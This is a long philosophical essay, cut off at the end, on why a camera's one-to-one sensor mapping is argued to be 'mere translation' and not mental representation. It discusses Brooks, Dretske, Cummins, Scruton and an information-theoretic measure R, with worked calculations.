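# Representation and mere translation: why a camera's sensor mapping is not mental representation

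## The camera argument and the terms it needs

A mental representation is a state inside a person, an animal or possibly a machine that is about something, usually something outside it. *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who sees a cab approaching and gets out of its way, or hails it. A popular explanation is that the pedestrian has a mental state whose content is the approaching cab, and that this state makes the sensible behaviour possible. *Problems of representation I* (Ryder, 2009) finds the notion of representation in virtually all theories in psychology and cognitive science, but it is hard to say which states qualify. A digital camera pointed at the cab also has internal states that match it, in finer detail than most people would remember, yet most theorists deny that the camera has a mental representation of a cab.

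Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, gave a compact argument for that denial. Most of the paper concerns simulated agents that have to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The camera takes up part of one paragraph, just before the formal definition of representation. Marstaller and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Neural Computation* in 2013, with the passage almost unchanged. In steps, the argument runs:

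1. The photo chip maps the structure of the scene one-to-one onto the camera's states.
2. The sensor inputs fully determine those states. The camera stores what comes in and extracts no information from it.
3. Taking a picture teaches the camera nothing about its environment that will affect its future states.
4. What a representation is about, meaning which feature of the environment it represents, depends on the goals of the system. A camera's states have no such functional specification.

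Conclusion: the camera translates the scene and does not represent it.

"Translation" means converting an input into another form by a fixed rule, without selecting from it or using it. Premise 1, that the sensor maps the scene one-to-one, is a concession. If matching the scene were enough for representation, a camera would represent it better than any eyewitness. Taken strictly, the premise is false, because a flat sensor can form the same image of a small object nearby and a large one far away. But the argument works just as well if "one-to-one" is replaced with "reliably".

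The remaining premises give different reasons for the same verdict, but the passage does not separate them. The output of a supermarket barcode reader depends entirely on the light that reaches it, yet the reader extracts something, because it discards nearly everything in the image and keeps a product number. So full determination by the sensors does not entail that nothing is extracted, although the 2012 text joins the two claims with an "i.e.". A system can also have a job without learning anything, as a simple thermostat does, or change with use without having goals, as a footpath across a lawn does. Someone who accepts the verdict on cameras therefore still has to decide which of the premises justifies it, and the choice matters when the system is a brain or a neural network.

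### The dispute with Brooks

The camera example in the paper arises from a debate about whether robots need internal representations. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published "Intelligence without Representation", in which he argued that robots can behave intelligently without an internal description of the world. Classical AI gave a robot a central processor that reasoned over explicit symbols for the things around it. Brooks instead proposed a "subsumption architecture", in which each layer of the control system produces its own behaviour and connects directly to the world and to the other layers, without a central description. The robot keeps looking at the world instead of consulting a model. Brooks thought intelligence required mobility, acute vision and the ability to behave appropriately in changing surroundings. According to Marstaller and colleagues, the approach reached insect-level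 intelligence, and Brooks expected to reach higher levels by adding layers.

Brooks's denial of representation was narrower than his article's title suggests. The key phrase in a set of online notes on the article, headed *Brooks*, is that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction" for the "bulkiest parts" of an intelligent system. This may leave room for representation in language, reasoning and memory. The same notes include a more radical remark, that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer". On that view, an engineer may find it useful to describe a circuit as representing a wall, but the robot merely turns when it gets close to the wall.

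Marstaller and colleagues thought this programme had gone badly over two decades. In their view, the engineering gets harder with every layer, and robots without representations had succeeded only on problems that are not "representation hungry". The philosopher Andy Clark's phrase describes problems that require past information or knowledge of the context beyond what the senses currently supply. Marstaller and colleagues proposed letting simulated evolution build the controllers, instead of designing them by hand, to see whether representations emerge.

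That test needs a strict definition. If any correlation between an internal state and the world counted as a representation, Brooks's robots would have had representations all along, and his thesis would be false by definition. Finding representations in evolved agents would be equally uninteresting, since an agent whose internal states merely copied its sensors would pass. The camera is the control case, because a definition that counts its sensor mapping as representation is too loose for the test. The authors had already presented a candidate measure at a 2009 conference (Marstaller, Hintze and Adami, 2010, *Measuring representation*), and the 2012 paper adds simulated evolution to it.

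The quarrel with Brooks has since acquired a theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cite his slogan that the world is its own best model and ask whether an agent could become generally capable without learning a model. They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which taking a given action in a given state leads to any particular next state with a fixed probability $p$. A world model, for them, supplies an estimate $\hat{p}$ of each such probability, with a bounded error. Now take an agent that accepts goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and suppose that for each goal its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Then the agent's choices alone fix a world model whose error satisfies

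$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an outsider can estimate the probability to within about 0.075 from the choices of an agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$. In the proof, the agent's first move commits it to one of two goals: that a certain transition happens at most $k$ times in a fixed number of tries, or that it happens more than $k$ times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so it switches from one move to the other as $k$ rises, and the outsider can estimate the probability from the switching point. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, a version of the procedure recovered the probabilities with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

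Part of Brooks's position survives, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at goals that its very next step must satisfy while its behaviour carries no usable information about the transition probabilities. A creature that only ever has to do the right thing next therefore needs no world model in this sense, and an insect-like robot might roughly fit that description. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, although for randomising agents the estimates are worse and the result requires $\delta$ below one half.

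Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy encodes a model but make no claim about whether the agent uses it, so the theorem settles less of the older dispute than its title suggests. "World model" is also a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) applies it to learned simulators and video generators, and allows that even a bare action policy may contain one implicitly. In the proof, an outsider extracts the model by putting questions to the agent, which leaves Brooks's remark about the eye of the observer unanswered. To answer it, we need to distinguish what someone else can learn from a state from what that state is about for the system it belongs to.

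### Representation, content and derived content

Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality". Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, illustrate it by contrasting a belief about icebergs with an iceberg, which is not about anything. States that have intentionality can be right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, thoughts, beliefs and perceptions can be assessed for truth and accuracy. A representation is an internal state that is about something and so can be accurate or inaccurate. Its content is what it is about and how it presents that thing as being, for example that a cab is approaching or that the wall is red.

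Martínez separates two questions that this definition raises: what makes a state a representation, and what fixes its content. Premises 2 and 3 of the camera argument concern the first question. Premise 4 connects the two, since according to it content depends on goals, and the camera has no content because it has no goals. The premise responds to a real difficulty. The camera's pixel values correlate with the cab, its paint, the light coming off the paint and the weather, and nothing about the correlations singles out one of these as what the pixels are about. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, make the same point about neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process input from the eyes. A cell there that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and a bit of surface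 texture. If correlation is enough for representation, the cell represents all three at once.

Misrepresentation means presenting the world as being a way it is not. Someone who looks at a white wall lit by a concealed red bulb may mistakenly believe that the wall is red. A camera pointed at the wall also produces reddish pixels, but it is hard to find a mistake in them, because they correspond to the light that arrived, as they always do. The error begins with the person who takes the photograph to show the colour of the paint. Martínez treats room for such failures as a constraint on any theory of representation. Marstaller and colleagues accept this constraint, holding that representations can misrepresent, whereas the information in sensors "always truthfully correlates with the environment". Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state wrong, but the most popular answers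 appeal to what the state is for.

A photograph of a dog is about a dog and can mislead, but it is not a counterexample because its content is derived, meaning that the photograph has this content only because people use or interpret it. The sign "%" means percent and a large red octagon means stop in the same way, and people could have agreed on other shapes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also counts the content of pictures, signposts and words as derived, since their aboutness seems to come from the minds that produce them. A state has original content if it has that content without any interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives thoughts as the standard case, since people could think about percentages before there was a conventional sign for them.

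The same article has a puzzle about photographs that slightly complicates the argument. Judy and Trudy are identical twins, and a snapshot shows Judy. Resemblance cannot make it a photo of Judy, because it resembles Trudy just as well. It is a photo of Judy because she was in front of the lens and played the right part in producing it. No viewer's opinion changes that, so a photograph's subject is not entirely a matter of interpretation. But causal traces are common. The rings in a tree stump are a trace of the years the tree lived, and an onlooker can count them, but nothing in the tree reads them, so, as Martínez puts it, they represent nothing to anything in the tree itself.

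The camera argument is about the same gap. The picture is of a dog for the people who look at it, but Marstaller and colleagues argue that nothing in the camera is about the dog for the camera. They are using a narrow notion of representation, on which an internal state has content for the system it belongs to, so their claim is compatible with looser uses of the word. Baker and colleagues, a mixed group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, doubt that there is one concept on which even they could all agree. In the loosest usage they describe, common in machine learning, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a heart rate represents excitement and a camera's memory represents what was photographed.

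Representing something is different from being conscious of it. The Transmitter's *When do neural representations give rise to mental representations?* suggests that only a shifting subset of an animal's mental representations may need to be conscious, so a state could be about a dog without anyone experiencing a dog.

### Entropy and information

Premises 1 and 2 concern correlation and determination, and for these there is an exact language. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 starts from uncertainty. Suppose a variable $X$ takes the values $x_i$ with probabilities $p(x_i)$. Its entropy is

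$$H(X) = -\sum_i p(x_i)\log_2 p(x_i)$$

and the unit, with logarithms to base 2, is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes of probability one half, which gives $H(X) = 1$ bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero, since nobody needs to look at it.

Now let someone write down the result of the fair toss. Call this copy $Y$. On its own $Y$ is as uncertain as the coin, so $H(Y) = 1$, but the pair also has an entropy of only one bit, because whoever knows one member knows the other. Mutual information measures the overlap:

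$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$$

Here $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair and $H(X|Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. For the coin and its copy, the mutual information is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. A scribe who gets one toss in ten wrong at random still conveys about 0.53 bits. A scribe who always writes the opposite result conveys the full bit, because the two variables predict each other perfectly. That kind of consistent error does not reduce mutual information. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches left for things on the right, yet their internal states depend on the visual stimulus as strongly as anyone else's.

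A third variable brings in the idea that the argument relies on most. Let a second scribe, who never sees the coin, copy the first scribe's note, and call this second copy $Z$. Considered alone, $Z$ shares one bit with the coin. But anybody who has already read the first note learns nothing more about the toss from the second. Conditional mutual information expresses this:

$$I(X;Z|Y) = H(X|Y) - H(X|Y,Z)$$

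Both terms on the right are zero here, so $I(X;Z|Y) = 0$. If the first note instead recorded an unrelated toss, the second copy would again provide one full bit about the coin. Replacing the coin with the environment $E$, the second copy with an agent's internal states $M$, and the first note with its sensor states $S$ gives $I(E;M|S)$, which Marstaller and colleagues call $R$.

Conditioning on a third variable can raise the mutual information between two others. Two fair coins tossed separately share no information. But once someone knows whether the results match, either coin reveals the other completely, so the conditional information is one bit. Similarly, an ambiguous sensor reading may reveal nothing about the world by itself but become informative when combined with something the agent has kept from a moment before.

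## Translation, recording and carrying information

### What the sensor keeps and what it loses

Wilson (2022), in *Reflecting, Registering, Recording and Representing*, separates three stages in how a camera produces a picture. First, the lens focuses light entering through the aperture into an optical image on the sensor. This image moves whenever something in the scene moves. Second, each light-sensitive cell, or photosite, adds up the light that reaches it during the exposure as electrical charge, and the camera writes the totals to a file. Third, software turns the file into a visible picture. At every stage, different scenes can produce the same state, so premise 1 of the camera argument is not strictly true.

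The lens discards depth. In the simplest model, with the camera at the origin and pointing along the $Z$ axis, light from a point at $(X, Y, Z)$ lands on the sensor at

$$x = f\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y = f\frac{Y}{Z}$$

where $f$ is the distance from the aperture to the sensor. Multiplying $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ by the same number leaves $x$ and $y$ unchanged. A cab twenty metres away and a perfect 1:20 model of it one metre away therefore produce the same outline, apart from differences in focus.

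The sensor merges colours. Light from a surface has some intensity $L(\lambda)$ at every visible wavelength $\lambda$, but the camera keeps only three numbers for it:

$$c_i = \int L(\lambda)\, s_i(\lambda)\, d\lambda, \qquad i = \text{red, green, blue}$$

where $s_i$ is the sensitivity of each colour channel. If an engineer describes the light by its intensity at 31 wavelengths, ten nanometres apart, the camera reduces 31 numbers to three, and many different spectra end up as the same triple. A white patch on a phone screen, which mixes three bands of light, can match a sheet of paper that reflects the whole of daylight. A photosite also adds up the light over its whole area, so a black-and-white check that is too fine for the sensor gives the same reading as plain grey.

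In most cameras, each photosite sits behind a filter of a single colour, and software then estimates the other two colour values from neighbouring photosites. About two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are therefore estimates, and finely striped cloth can come out with coloured fringes that were never in the scene. The mapping from scene to file also varies between exposures, because the number of photons reaching each photosite varies randomly. A photosite that collects 10,000 photons on average will typically be off by about 100 in any one exposure.

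Marstaller and colleagues may have meant something weaker, that the chip copies the pattern of light falling on it, which is closer to what a camera does. Wilson, following the philosopher John Kulvicki, points out that nobody can record Descartes, only a pattern of light and dark that he caused. On this reading, the loss of depth no longer counts against the premise, since the light image was already flat, but the merged colours and the averaging still do. An even weaker claim is that the file preserves the readings of the photosites. That is true of an uncompressed file, and it is enough for the argument.

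Cameras and perceivers both discard a lot of information, but this doesn't make a camera any more like a perceiver. To recognise a cab, a system has to respond in the same way to a cab at ten metres and a cab at thirty, and differently to a toy cab. The camera's pixels change greatly between the two distances, while a toy in the right position produces the same pixels as a real cab. Optics and wiring determine which information the camera discards, regardless of which differences matter for recognising things.

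### Why a perfect mapping would not help

If a camera had none of these defects, every difference in the scene would make a difference in its memory. It still wouldn't be much closer to representing the scene, because one-to-one mappings are very easy to find. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten pixels with ten houses, and each is a one-to-one mapping. Requiring the mapping to preserve structure excludes less than one might expect. For any of these pairings, we can call two pixels "linked" when their houses are next door to each other. The links among the pixels then mirror the layout of the street exactly, even though nobody would have a reason to be interested in them.

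Cummins (1989), in *Interpretational Semantics*, worked through the difficulty with an adding machine. The machine never handles numbers, only button presses and display states. It counts as adding because there is an interpretation $I$, which assigns numbers to these physical states, such that the display the machine produces always stands for the sum of the numbers entered. If $g$ is the function from button presses to displays, then

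$$g(x) = y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad +(I(x)) = I(y)$$

On this account the machine represents numbers because it adds, and the labels on the buttons are irrelevant. If someone scrambled the labels, a patient user could still work out which button stood for which number.

Cummins then argues that allowing any one-to-one mapping to serve as an interpretation is "much too liberal", since it would turn every adding machine into a multiplying machine. The user enters 2 and 2, sees "4" and reads it as the product, 4. The user then enters 1 and 3, sees "4" again and has to read it as 3. The user can keep this up only by ignoring the display and working out the products elsewhere, so the machine isn't doing the multiplication. Requiring the two operations to share a structure rules out this mapping, because multiplying any number by zero gives zero, and no number plays the same role in addition.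 But Cummins considers the requirement still too weak, since a simple adder would then also compute $2\pi(x+y)$. The requirement even allows a restricted form of multiplication. If every number $n$ on the machine stands for $2^n$, then entering 2 and 3 and getting 5 amounts to multiplying 4 by 8 and getting 32, and the two operations share the same structure.

Cummins would like to allow only "direct" interpretations, in which the system does the computing and the interpretation adds little, but he admits that he can't define directness. A similar problem arises if the display "5" is taken to stand for Richard Nixon. The machine then also computes a function that is like addition except that it has Nixon wherever 5 would appear. Cummins thinks this function is obviously contrived, but he has no general account of what is wrong with it.

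Cummins doesn't treat any of this as a refutation. He accepts that content in his sense is easy to come by, because an engineer can explain how the machine adds without showing that addition is the only thing it does. He also limits the claim to the kind of representation that computational explanations use, which he distinguishes from the aboutness of thoughts. Even by this permissive standard, an ordinary camera is a weak candidate for representation. On his account, what a symbol represents depends on the processes that operate on it, which have to run in step with the thing represented. A stored picture of a cab doesn't change as the cab drives away. A camera whose autofocus predicts where the cab will be in the next frame would be a stronger candidate.

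Others conclude from the same observation that representation requires more than a mapping. Tonneau, reviewing a book by the philosopher William Ramsey, repeats John Searle's example of the stomach, whose states during digestion could be described by a mathematician with a function. If such a mapping were enough for representation, the stomach would represent the function's values. Tonneau argues that a useful definition has to allow for some representations without implying that they are everywhere.

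In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan argues that a mapping must also be used in the right way to count as a representation. She grants that there will usually be a homomorphism, a mapping that preserves relations, between the states of a visual system and the things in view, but "homomorphisms are cheap", and a causal link would not be enough either. An internal structure has a content such as "edge" only because the device uses it in ways that help the organism see. Her example is a mechanism that computes depth from the differences between two retinal images, and whose states correlate with the edges of objects. She imagines an exact duplicate on a planet where light behaves differently, so that the same states correlate with shadows, and where tracking shadows helps the creatures see their surroundings. The mathematics and hardware are identical, but it would be wrong to describe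 the duplicate as representing edges.

The camera argument may not be compatible with all of Egan's position. In her view, the choice among candidate contents also depends on what the theorist is trying to explain, and talk of edges is a gloss on a mathematical theory that does not need it. The first claim in Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* is that calling a state a representation presupposes no special relation between the state and what it is about. Marstaller and colleagues propose to measure the difference between a camera and a brain, so they need it to be a difference in the systems. They can agree with Egan that use is necessary, but not that content is partly a matter of convenience.

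### Rules, recordings, codes and signals

Translation, in the sense Marstaller and colleagues give the word, needs only a fixed rule. A program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. It would do the same to a column of house numbers, because nothing in the rule concerns temperature. A camera's circuit translates in this sense when it turns the charge in a photosite into a number.

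Roth's *Haugeland on Representational Genera* summarises the philosopher John Haugeland's essay on the differences between pictures and sentences. Haugeland argued that photographing a written description does not translate it into a picture. To think it does is to confuse representing with recording, which is a copying process that needs no understanding of what it copies. If the page describes a dog, the photograph shows dark marks on a light background and no dog. A reader can recover the description from the photograph if it is sharp enough.

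According to Haugeland, pictures and sentences cannot be mechanically converted into each other because they have different kinds of content. The sentence "the Earth is round" picks out an object and attributes a property to it, and it would still be true if the Earth were transparent. A silhouette of the Earth against a bright background presents a pattern of light and dark from some viewpoint, and a transparent Earth would not produce it. Getting from the silhouette to the sentence takes "wits", by which Haugeland meant familiarity with the world. A person who knows that this kind of light pattern normally comes from a round solid body can supply the missing object and property. Photo-captioning software is not a clear counterexample, because it relies on what it has learned from a very large number of other pictures and texts.

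The contrast may be less sharp than Haugeland thought. In the discussion below Roth's post, one reader arranged the cases on a scale, from full-size models through photographs, drawings and the London Underground map to sentences, with each step preserving less of the object's structure. Another pointed out that a picture and a sentence can be about the same dog, if "content" means the thing represented. Neither remark undermines the distinction between recording and representing. The vocabulary is awkward, though, because what Marstaller and colleagues call "mere translation" is recording in Haugeland's terms, and for him a camera can't translate at all.

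Kulvicki developed the idea of recording further, and Wilson adopts his version. A recording relates two instances of a pattern through a "witless" process, and it must allow playback, as a sound file does. A process is witless if its steps do not depend on what is being recorded. A technician may mix the chemicals and time the development carefully without knowing what is on the film. A camera fits this description because it goes through the same steps whether it faces a cab or the inside of a lens cap.

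An encoding gets its content from whatever it encodes. Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, starts from Morse code, in which three dots encode the letter S. The dots are useful because a telegraph can send them, but they mean S only because people already had the letter and agreed on the substitution. The numbers in a picture file work the same way. The triple (255, 0, 0) means red because a colour standard puts the red channel first. If the engineers had put the blue channel first, the same triple would mean blue.

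Bickhard builds on this to argue that it is incoherent to suppose that all representation is encoding. One code can borrow its content from another, which borrows from a third, but the chain has to end somewhere. The element at the end, "X", cannot get its content from any other representation, so it would have to get it from itself, and "X represents whatever X represents" gives it no content. Bickhard applies this conclusion to theories of perception. A scientist notices that certain activity in a frog's retina goes along with certain patterns of light, and says that the activity encodes them. The scientist knows both ends of this correspondence, but the frog has access to only one of them and knows nothing about light patterns. Bickhard also points out that every law of nature supplies an unlimited number of such correspondences.

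The regress argument seems decisive against anyone who thinks the pixel values have content for the camera because a standard assigns it. It is less decisive against theories of perception in general, because it assumes that an element at the bottom must get its content either from another representation or from itself. Someone who thinks content comes from a causal relation plus a biological function will deny this, since neither is a representation. Bickhard answers that a mere correspondence never amounts to knowledge, but that is a separate claim, which the regress does not establish.

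The best-known attempt to start from correspondence is Fred Dretske's. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined what a single signal tells about its source. Let $r$ be the signal and $k$ whatever the receiver already knows. The signal carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

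A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if its reading guarantees that there is some. The dependence has to be lawful, so a thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in but not about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm.

Dretske gives three reasons for demanding certainty. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a cab is yellow, at 0.91, and the information that it is empty, also at 0.91, without carrying the information that it is both, which has a probability of about 0.83 if the two are independent. Second, a lower threshold would violate what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, the sound in the hall carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing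 carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information too. If each link were only 91 per cent reliable, the chance that ten in a row all hold would be about 39 per cent. Third, he argues that a high probability is not enough for knowledge. If a bag contains 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know that a ball is red just from the fact that it came out of the bag.

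Dretske's definition is much stricter than Shannon's measure, which is an average over all the signals a source might send. The scribe who gets one coin toss in ten wrong still conveys information by Shannon's measure, but in Dretske's sense none of the scribe's notes carries the information that the coin landed heads. In the more usual, looser sense, a state carries information if it reduces uncertainty, as the scribe's notes do.

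Dretske holds that talk of information always takes some "channel conditions" as fixed, so a real instrument can meet the strict standard even though springs can weaken and pranksters can interfere. He admits that the choice of conditions is partly pragmatic. That choice can affect what information a photograph carries. If model cabs are a live possibility, a photograph does not carry the information that a full-sized cab was in the street, because a model one metre away would have produced the same outline. If the absence of models is a channel condition, the photograph does carry that information. The failure of premise 1 therefore limits what anyone can learn from a camera's states, and the extent of the limit depends on what that person may take for granted.

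Information in Dretske's sense differs from the content of a thought in two ways. A signal carries many pieces of information at once, since any signal that carries the information that a thing is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle. A signal also cannot carry false information, because whatever it carries has a probability of 1 given the signal and is therefore true. A belief has more specific content and can be false. Dretske knew that carrying information is not enough for belief, and he accepted that voltmeters and radios carry information. He wrote that a computer that could only pass along what it received would be "merely a sophisticated transducer". Marstaller and colleagues reached nearly the same verdict on the camera about three decades later. In Dretske's account, the role that the internal structure acquires through learning turns such a signal into a belief.

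A camera translates, records and carries information, and its files encode colours for the people who wrote the standard. It could still represent, since an eye also converts light by fairly fixed rules and carries information about the scene. To call what the camera does "mere translation" is therefore to claim that nothing more is going on, and premises 2 to 4 have to support that claim.

### Scruton's ideal photograph

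In the philosophy of art, Scruton (1981) reached a similar conclusion about cameras. He argued in *Photography and Representation* that an "ideal" photograph does not represent anything. This ideal is a fiction he devised to isolate what is distinctive about photography, and he conceded that real photographers also use painters' methods.

Scruton distinguishes paintings from ideal photographs by how they relate to their subjects. A painting of a man need not be of any particular man, and its subject may not exist or may never have looked like that. What it shows depends on what the painter was thinking. An ideal photograph is caused by its subject, so the subject must have existed and looked roughly as it does in the picture at a particular moment. Scruton argues that a picture represents its subject only if it expresses a thought about it, and the causal process that produces a photograph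 requires no such thought. He concludes that an ideal photograph is a substitute for looking at the thing, and that it can present what was there but "cannot tell us how to see it".

Scruton uses fiction to test whether photographs represent. If a photographer drapes a model and calls the result *Venus*, Scruton says that the photographer has made the model represent Venus and that the camera has only passed on the model's appearance. The philosopher Richard Wollheim offered him a harder case, a photograph of a drunken tramp with the title *Silenus*, after the drunken companion of Dionysus. Scruton answered that the camera does no more than a finger would if someone pointed at the tramp and said "Silenus", and nobody thinks that fingers are representations. He also considers an electron microscope that punches a code for a crystal's structure onto paper tape. He argues that if the tape represented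 the crystal, then any effect from which someone could infer its cause would represent that cause, and the notion of representation would become uninteresting.

Most critics have replied that photographers' intentions matter more than Scruton allows. Rodas Lisanti recounts a version by David Davies, who draws on the photographer Henri Cartier-Bresson and the theorist Rudolf Arnheim to argue that photographs have features of their own, which photographers use to communicate thoughts. The reply is plausible for real photographs, but Phillips (2009), in *Photography and Causation*, points out that it does not refute Scruton's argument, because Scruton defined the ideal photograph to exclude those intentions.

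Phillips, who now publishes as Dawn Wilson, has a better objection. She argues that if the relation between a photograph and the world is purely causal, Scruton is not entitled to say that the photograph has a subject. Waves leave a line of debris on a beach, but the line is not a picture of the tide. Her own example is a photograph of a toy horse on a wall, near a road, a church and a lamp post. All of these helped to cause the image, as did the light source and the film, so causation alone does not make the horse the subject. A brush and a tube of yellow ochre also help to cause a painting, but the painting is not of them. So either the ideal photograph has no subject, or something besides causation gives it one. The example of the twin and the snapshot of Judy raises the same question, since Judy was only one of the many things in front of the lens.

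In her 2022 paper, Wilson goes further and denies that photographs have to be records. On her account, exposure leaves only a register of light, and someone must still produce an image from it, with or without deliberate choices. The photographer Vincent Duault made a self-portrait by painting developer onto exposed paper with his fingers, so that parts of his face appeared as contours and the rest stayed blank. Wilson counts the result as fully a photograph. Mark Windsor holds that the register is already a latent image, and Wilson wrote *What is a Photographic Register?* in reply to him. Some philosophers share Scruton's suspicion without relying on his reasoning. *The Real Challenge to Photography (as Communicative Representational Art)* finds it unclear what his argument is, and defends the narrower claim that "authentic" photography cannot develop as fully as painting can into an art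 that communicates by representing.

Scruton, like Marstaller and colleagues, thinks that an accurate likeness is not enough for representation, and that it falls short because the process leads from the scene to the image without anyone's thoughts or goals shaping the result. Phillips's objection also applies to the camera's internal states, since causation is no better than correlation at singling out what the pixel values are about.

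But Scruton is writing about pictures, and the thought missing from his ideal photograph is the photographer's. If a photographer expresses a thought about a cab, the picture meets his condition, but this does not give the camera a thought of its own. His condition also cannot serve as a general account of mental representation. If a state could represent only by expressing a thought about its subject, that thought, which also represents the subject, would have to express a further thought, and so on without end. Perception is also a problem for the contrast between causes and thoughts. People see cabs because cabs cause changes in their eyes, so being caused by a subject does not prevent a state from representing it.

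## Determined by the sensors: a measure that gives the camera zero

Marstaller and colleagues built their measure $R$ around premise 2 of the camera argument, that the sensors fully determine the camera's states and the camera extracts nothing. As before, $E$ is the environment, $S$ the sensor states and $M$ the internal states, which in their agents include the motor outputs. There are two ways to write the measure:

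$$R = I(E;M|S) = I(E;M) - I(E;M;S)$$

The first expression is the conditional information from the example of the two scribes. The second gives the same number by taking the information that $M$ shares with $E$ and subtracting the three-way term $I(E;M;S)$, the part that the sensors account for. *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems* (Schossau, Adami and Hintze, 2018) informally describes $R$ as "what a brain knows about its world with its eyes closed".

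For calculations it is easier to write $R$ as a drop in uncertainty, either about the environment or about the internal states:

$$R = H(E|S) - H(E|S,M) = H(M|S) - H(M|S,E)$$

The last form gives a two-line proof that the camera scores zero. Suppose $M = f(S)$ for some function $f$. Then whoever knows $S$ also knows $M$, with or without $E$, so

$$H(M|S) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad H(M|S,E) = 0, \quad\text{hence}\quad R = 0$$

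Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, also concludes that a simple camera has zero representation on this measure, even though it can make copies of the world larger than ten million bits.

The proof holds for any $f$. If the pixels count as $S$, a camera that copies its pixels scores zero, as do a barcode reader that reduces them to a product number and an image-recognition network that processes one picture at a time. The measure therefore captures only half of premise 2, because it detects whether the current sensor state fixes the internal states but not whether the system has extracted anything.

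$R$ can be zero even if the sensors don't fully determine $M$. Heat in a camera's electronics adds small random errors between the chip and the file, so the file is not strictly a function of the chip's state. But these errors are unrelated to the scene, so knowing $E$ would not help predict them. $H(M|S)$ and $H(M|S,E)$ are therefore equal, and $R$ is still zero. $R$ can be positive only if $M$ is connected with the environment by some route other than the current sensor state.

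### Testing the measure on small systems

Take a world that consists of one lamp, on or off with equal probability. A perfect sensor reads the lamp and the camera copies the reading, so $M = S = E$. Then

$$I(E;M) = H(E) - H(E|M) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

$$R = H(E|S) - H(E|S,M) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

This is the case Marstaller and colleagues had in mind. The camera's state matches the world perfectly, and the measure gives it no credit.

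The next device is a video recorder with a noisier sensor and enough memory for one frame. The lamp stays in the same state from one moment to the next with probability 0.9. The sensor gives the wrong reading with probability 0.2, independently each time. $S$ is the current reading and $M$ is the previous one, which the device has stored unchanged.

The stored reading is wrong about the lamp's present state if the old reading was right and the lamp has since switched, or if the old reading was wrong and the lamp has not. The probability of this is

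$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

so the stored reading is right about the present with probability 0.74. The current reading is right with probability 0.8, and on its own it leaves an uncertainty of

$$H(E|S) = -0.2\log_2 0.2 - 0.8\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who can see both readings can tell whether they agree. The readings agree and are both right with probability $0.8 \times 0.74 = 0.592$, and they agree and are both wrong with probability $0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.052$. They disagree and only the current reading is right with probability $0.8 \times 0.26 = 0.208$, and they disagree and only the other reading is right with probability $0.2 \times 0.74 = 0.148$.

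| The two readings | Probability | Chance that the current reading is wrong | Uncertainty left about the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree | 0.644 | 0.052 / 0.644 ≈ 0.081 | 0.405 bits |
| disagree | 0.356 | 0.148 / 0.356 ≈ 0.416 | 0.979 bits |

Averaging the last column gives $H(E|S,M) \approx 0.644 \times 0.405 + 0.356 \times 0.979 \approx 0.609$ bits, and so

$$R \approx 0.722 - 0.609 \approx 0.11 \text{ bits}$$

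The subtraction formula gives the same result. The stored reading shares about 0.17 bits with the lamp's present state, and subtracting the three-way term of about 0.06 bits leaves 0.11 bits.

So a noisy video recorder scores above zero. It follows a fixed rule and does nothing with the frame it keeps, and nobody would say it has a better claim to represent the lamp than the camera does. The score is positive because two imperfect readings give an observer who can compare them more information than one. Marstaller and colleagues could reply that a recorder is not the camera in their example, but they fault that camera because it "simply stores what it received through its inputs", and storage is what raises $R$. An ordinary digital camera also has a memory card. If someone photographs a street and then puts the lens cap on, the sensor state carries no information about the street but the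 card carries a great deal, so the camera does very well by the eyes-closed standard.

Marstaller and colleagues also define a version of the measure for the recent past, $R_{t-1} = I(E_{t-1};M_t|S_t)$, where $t$ is the time step. The recorder scores higher on this version, about 0.22 bits, because its stored reading was taken from the earlier state. A delay alone can therefore produce a higher score for the past than for the present, a pattern that Marstaller and colleagues also found in their evolved agents.

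Next, leave the recorder's memory alone and replace its sensor with a perfect one. The stored reading is now right about the present lamp nine times in ten, and the information it shares with the lamp rises from 0.17 to 0.53 bits. But $R$ falls to zero. A perfect sensor leaves no uncertainty about $E$, so $H(E|S) = 0$ and

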